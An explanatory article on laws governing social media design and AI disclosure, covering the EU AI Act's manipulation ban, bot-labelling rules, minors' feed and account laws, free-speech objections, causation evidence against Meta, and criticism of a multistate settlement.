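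The EU's AI Act adds a ban on harmful manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. The ban covers only AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty.

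The ban applies if a system is designed to distort people's behaviour or has that effect, so a company can't avoid it simply by showing that it meant no harm. But the other conditions are hard to meet. A system that detects gambling addicts and pushes them to bet might meet them, but an ordinary engagement-ranked feed that makes someone lose an hour of sleep probably wouldn't.

### Laws on undisclosed bots

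The AI Act also has disclosure rules that take effect in August 2026. Companies that provide AI systems must design any that talk to people to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes realistic AI-made images or recordings of real people must label them. The same applies to AI-written text published to inform the public on important matters, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

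A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but a clear disclosure makes the bot legal. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, produced without a person, so an account may not count as a bot if its operator writes a fair share of the posts by hand. The law does not require platforms to find or remove bots.

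Fake popularity is easier to regulate than fake conversation because someone has to sell it. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission reached a $2.5 million settlement with the owner of Devumi, a company that sold fake followers. Since October 2024, a federal rule has banned selling fake followers and views generated by bots, and knowingly buying them to exaggerate one's influence for commercial purposes. The rule generally doesn't cover fake support for a political cause.

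All these laws target people who intend to deceive, so they are easy to defend but hard to enforce. California's law, for example, won't make the operators of a bot farm run by Russia's security service label its accounts. The laws can do more about domestic businesses, which can be identified, located and fined.

### Laws on minors' feeds and access

Some lawmakers have regulated what minors see on platforms, and others have regulated whether minors may have accounts. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, requires platforms to get a parent's consent before giving minors a feed based on their personal data. New York passed a similar law that year, which takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the detailed rules.

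In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the California law stand against a challenge by NetChoice, an industry group, but blocked the part that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. That ruling is in tension with the New Mexico judge's view that like counts are among the features least connected with content. A settlement avoids the conflict because a company can agree to a limit that the state might not have the power to impose.

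Florida's law bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A federal appeals court allowed the state to start enforcing it in November 2025 while the litigation continued. Australia went further the following month, requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to keep out everyone under 16, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. Its online safety regulator said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

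That number doesn't show how many teenagers stopped using social media, since some had several accounts and others will have opened new ones. Bans on access also leave a platform's design unchanged for everyone who still uses it. They might weaken the case for safer feeds if companies can argue that children are no longer supposed to be on the platform.

### Is a feed's design a form of speech?

The companies' main constitutional objection is that laws like SB 976 restrict speech. In its lawsuit against California, Meta (2025) argues that the law stops it from giving teenagers the kind of edited compilation that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody*. Some civil-liberties advocates add that nobody would scroll for hours through dull videos. They argue that a lawsuit about infinite scroll is therefore really about the appeal of the posts, and that calling it a design case is a way around Section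 230.

If the same posts do less harm when an app stops sending notifications at midnight, the difference comes from the app's design, even though features like infinite scroll can't harm anyone without posts to show. A rule about notifications at night also treats every post alike, so a government can't easily use it to silence its critics.

The objection is much stronger against rules on ranking. Ranking determines which speakers people hear, and a state that could order a platform to demote "divisive" posts could use that power against protesters. A rule that lets users choose an unpersonalised feed is less dangerous because it doesn't favour any viewpoint. It still affects speech, since small creators may lose the audience they reached through recommendations, and teenagers have a right to receive information too.

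### Can anyone prove that a feed caused the harm?

Scientists are still divided on whether social media harms mental health, but a civil plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than not. In New Mexico, a company's conduct also doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. The judge there compared Meta with companies that had jointly sold lead paint in California, where a court held that each could be liable for the whole problem if it had played a substantial part.

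It is easier to prove harm to a population than to a particular person. The state's expert, Zachary Ward, estimated that 21% of New Mexico's 11- to 17-year-olds with at least one mental health problem wouldn't have had it without social media. Even if this is exactly right, there is only a 21% chance that social media made the difference for one of those young people picked at random, well short of "more likely than not". A state can sue over the whole 21% without identifying anyone. An individual like K.G.M. needs further evidence from her own life, such as when her symptoms began and how she used the apps.

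Ward's estimate covers all social media, including TikTok and YouTube, which American teenagers use more than Instagram. It also doesn't separate the effects of Meta's design from those of the posts. The judge relied on school staff who testified that Instagram caused them more trouble than other apps. Their testimony is useful evidence about bullying and distraction, but weaker evidence about depression. A verdict or nuisance finding therefore shows that the evidence met a court's standard, but doesn't settle the scientific dispute.

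### Are the remedies too weak?

Other critics say the penalties for companies are too light. The guaranteed $12.1 billion is spread over ten years, and each year's share of about $1.2 billion is roughly 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. EPIC objects that Meta can still collect behavioural data and use it to keep people on its apps, and that many of the terms overlap with protections Meta already claimed to offer. Meetali Jain of the advocacy group Tech Justice Law told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement relies too much on parents. The auditor's reports will apparently be confidential and its recommendations aren't binding, although Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness.

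The states' best defence of the settlement is that a trial could have given them less. A jury might have rejected their claims, or an appeals court might have found that Section 230 blocked them. Even after finding Meta liable, the New Mexico judge left its ranking alone. The settlement makes earlier promises enforceable and changes the defaults within months, whereas an appeal could have taken years. California Attorney General's Office (2026) called the changes "massive transformations", which is an exaggeration because the deal leaves the default feed as it was. But the two-hour limit, which a teenager can't remove, goes well beyond the optional reminders that platforms usually offer.

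The effect of the changes will depend on how teenagers respond. They might sleep more, or they might switch to TikTok at midnight. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants independent measurements of the harm that young people experience, because harm can continue even when an audit finds every setting in place. Florida refused to settle, so if Meta keeps its old settings there, researchers could help measure the effect by comparing Florida's teenagers with those in neighbouring states, before and after the change. If Meta introduces the new settings nationwide, they won't be able to make that comparison.
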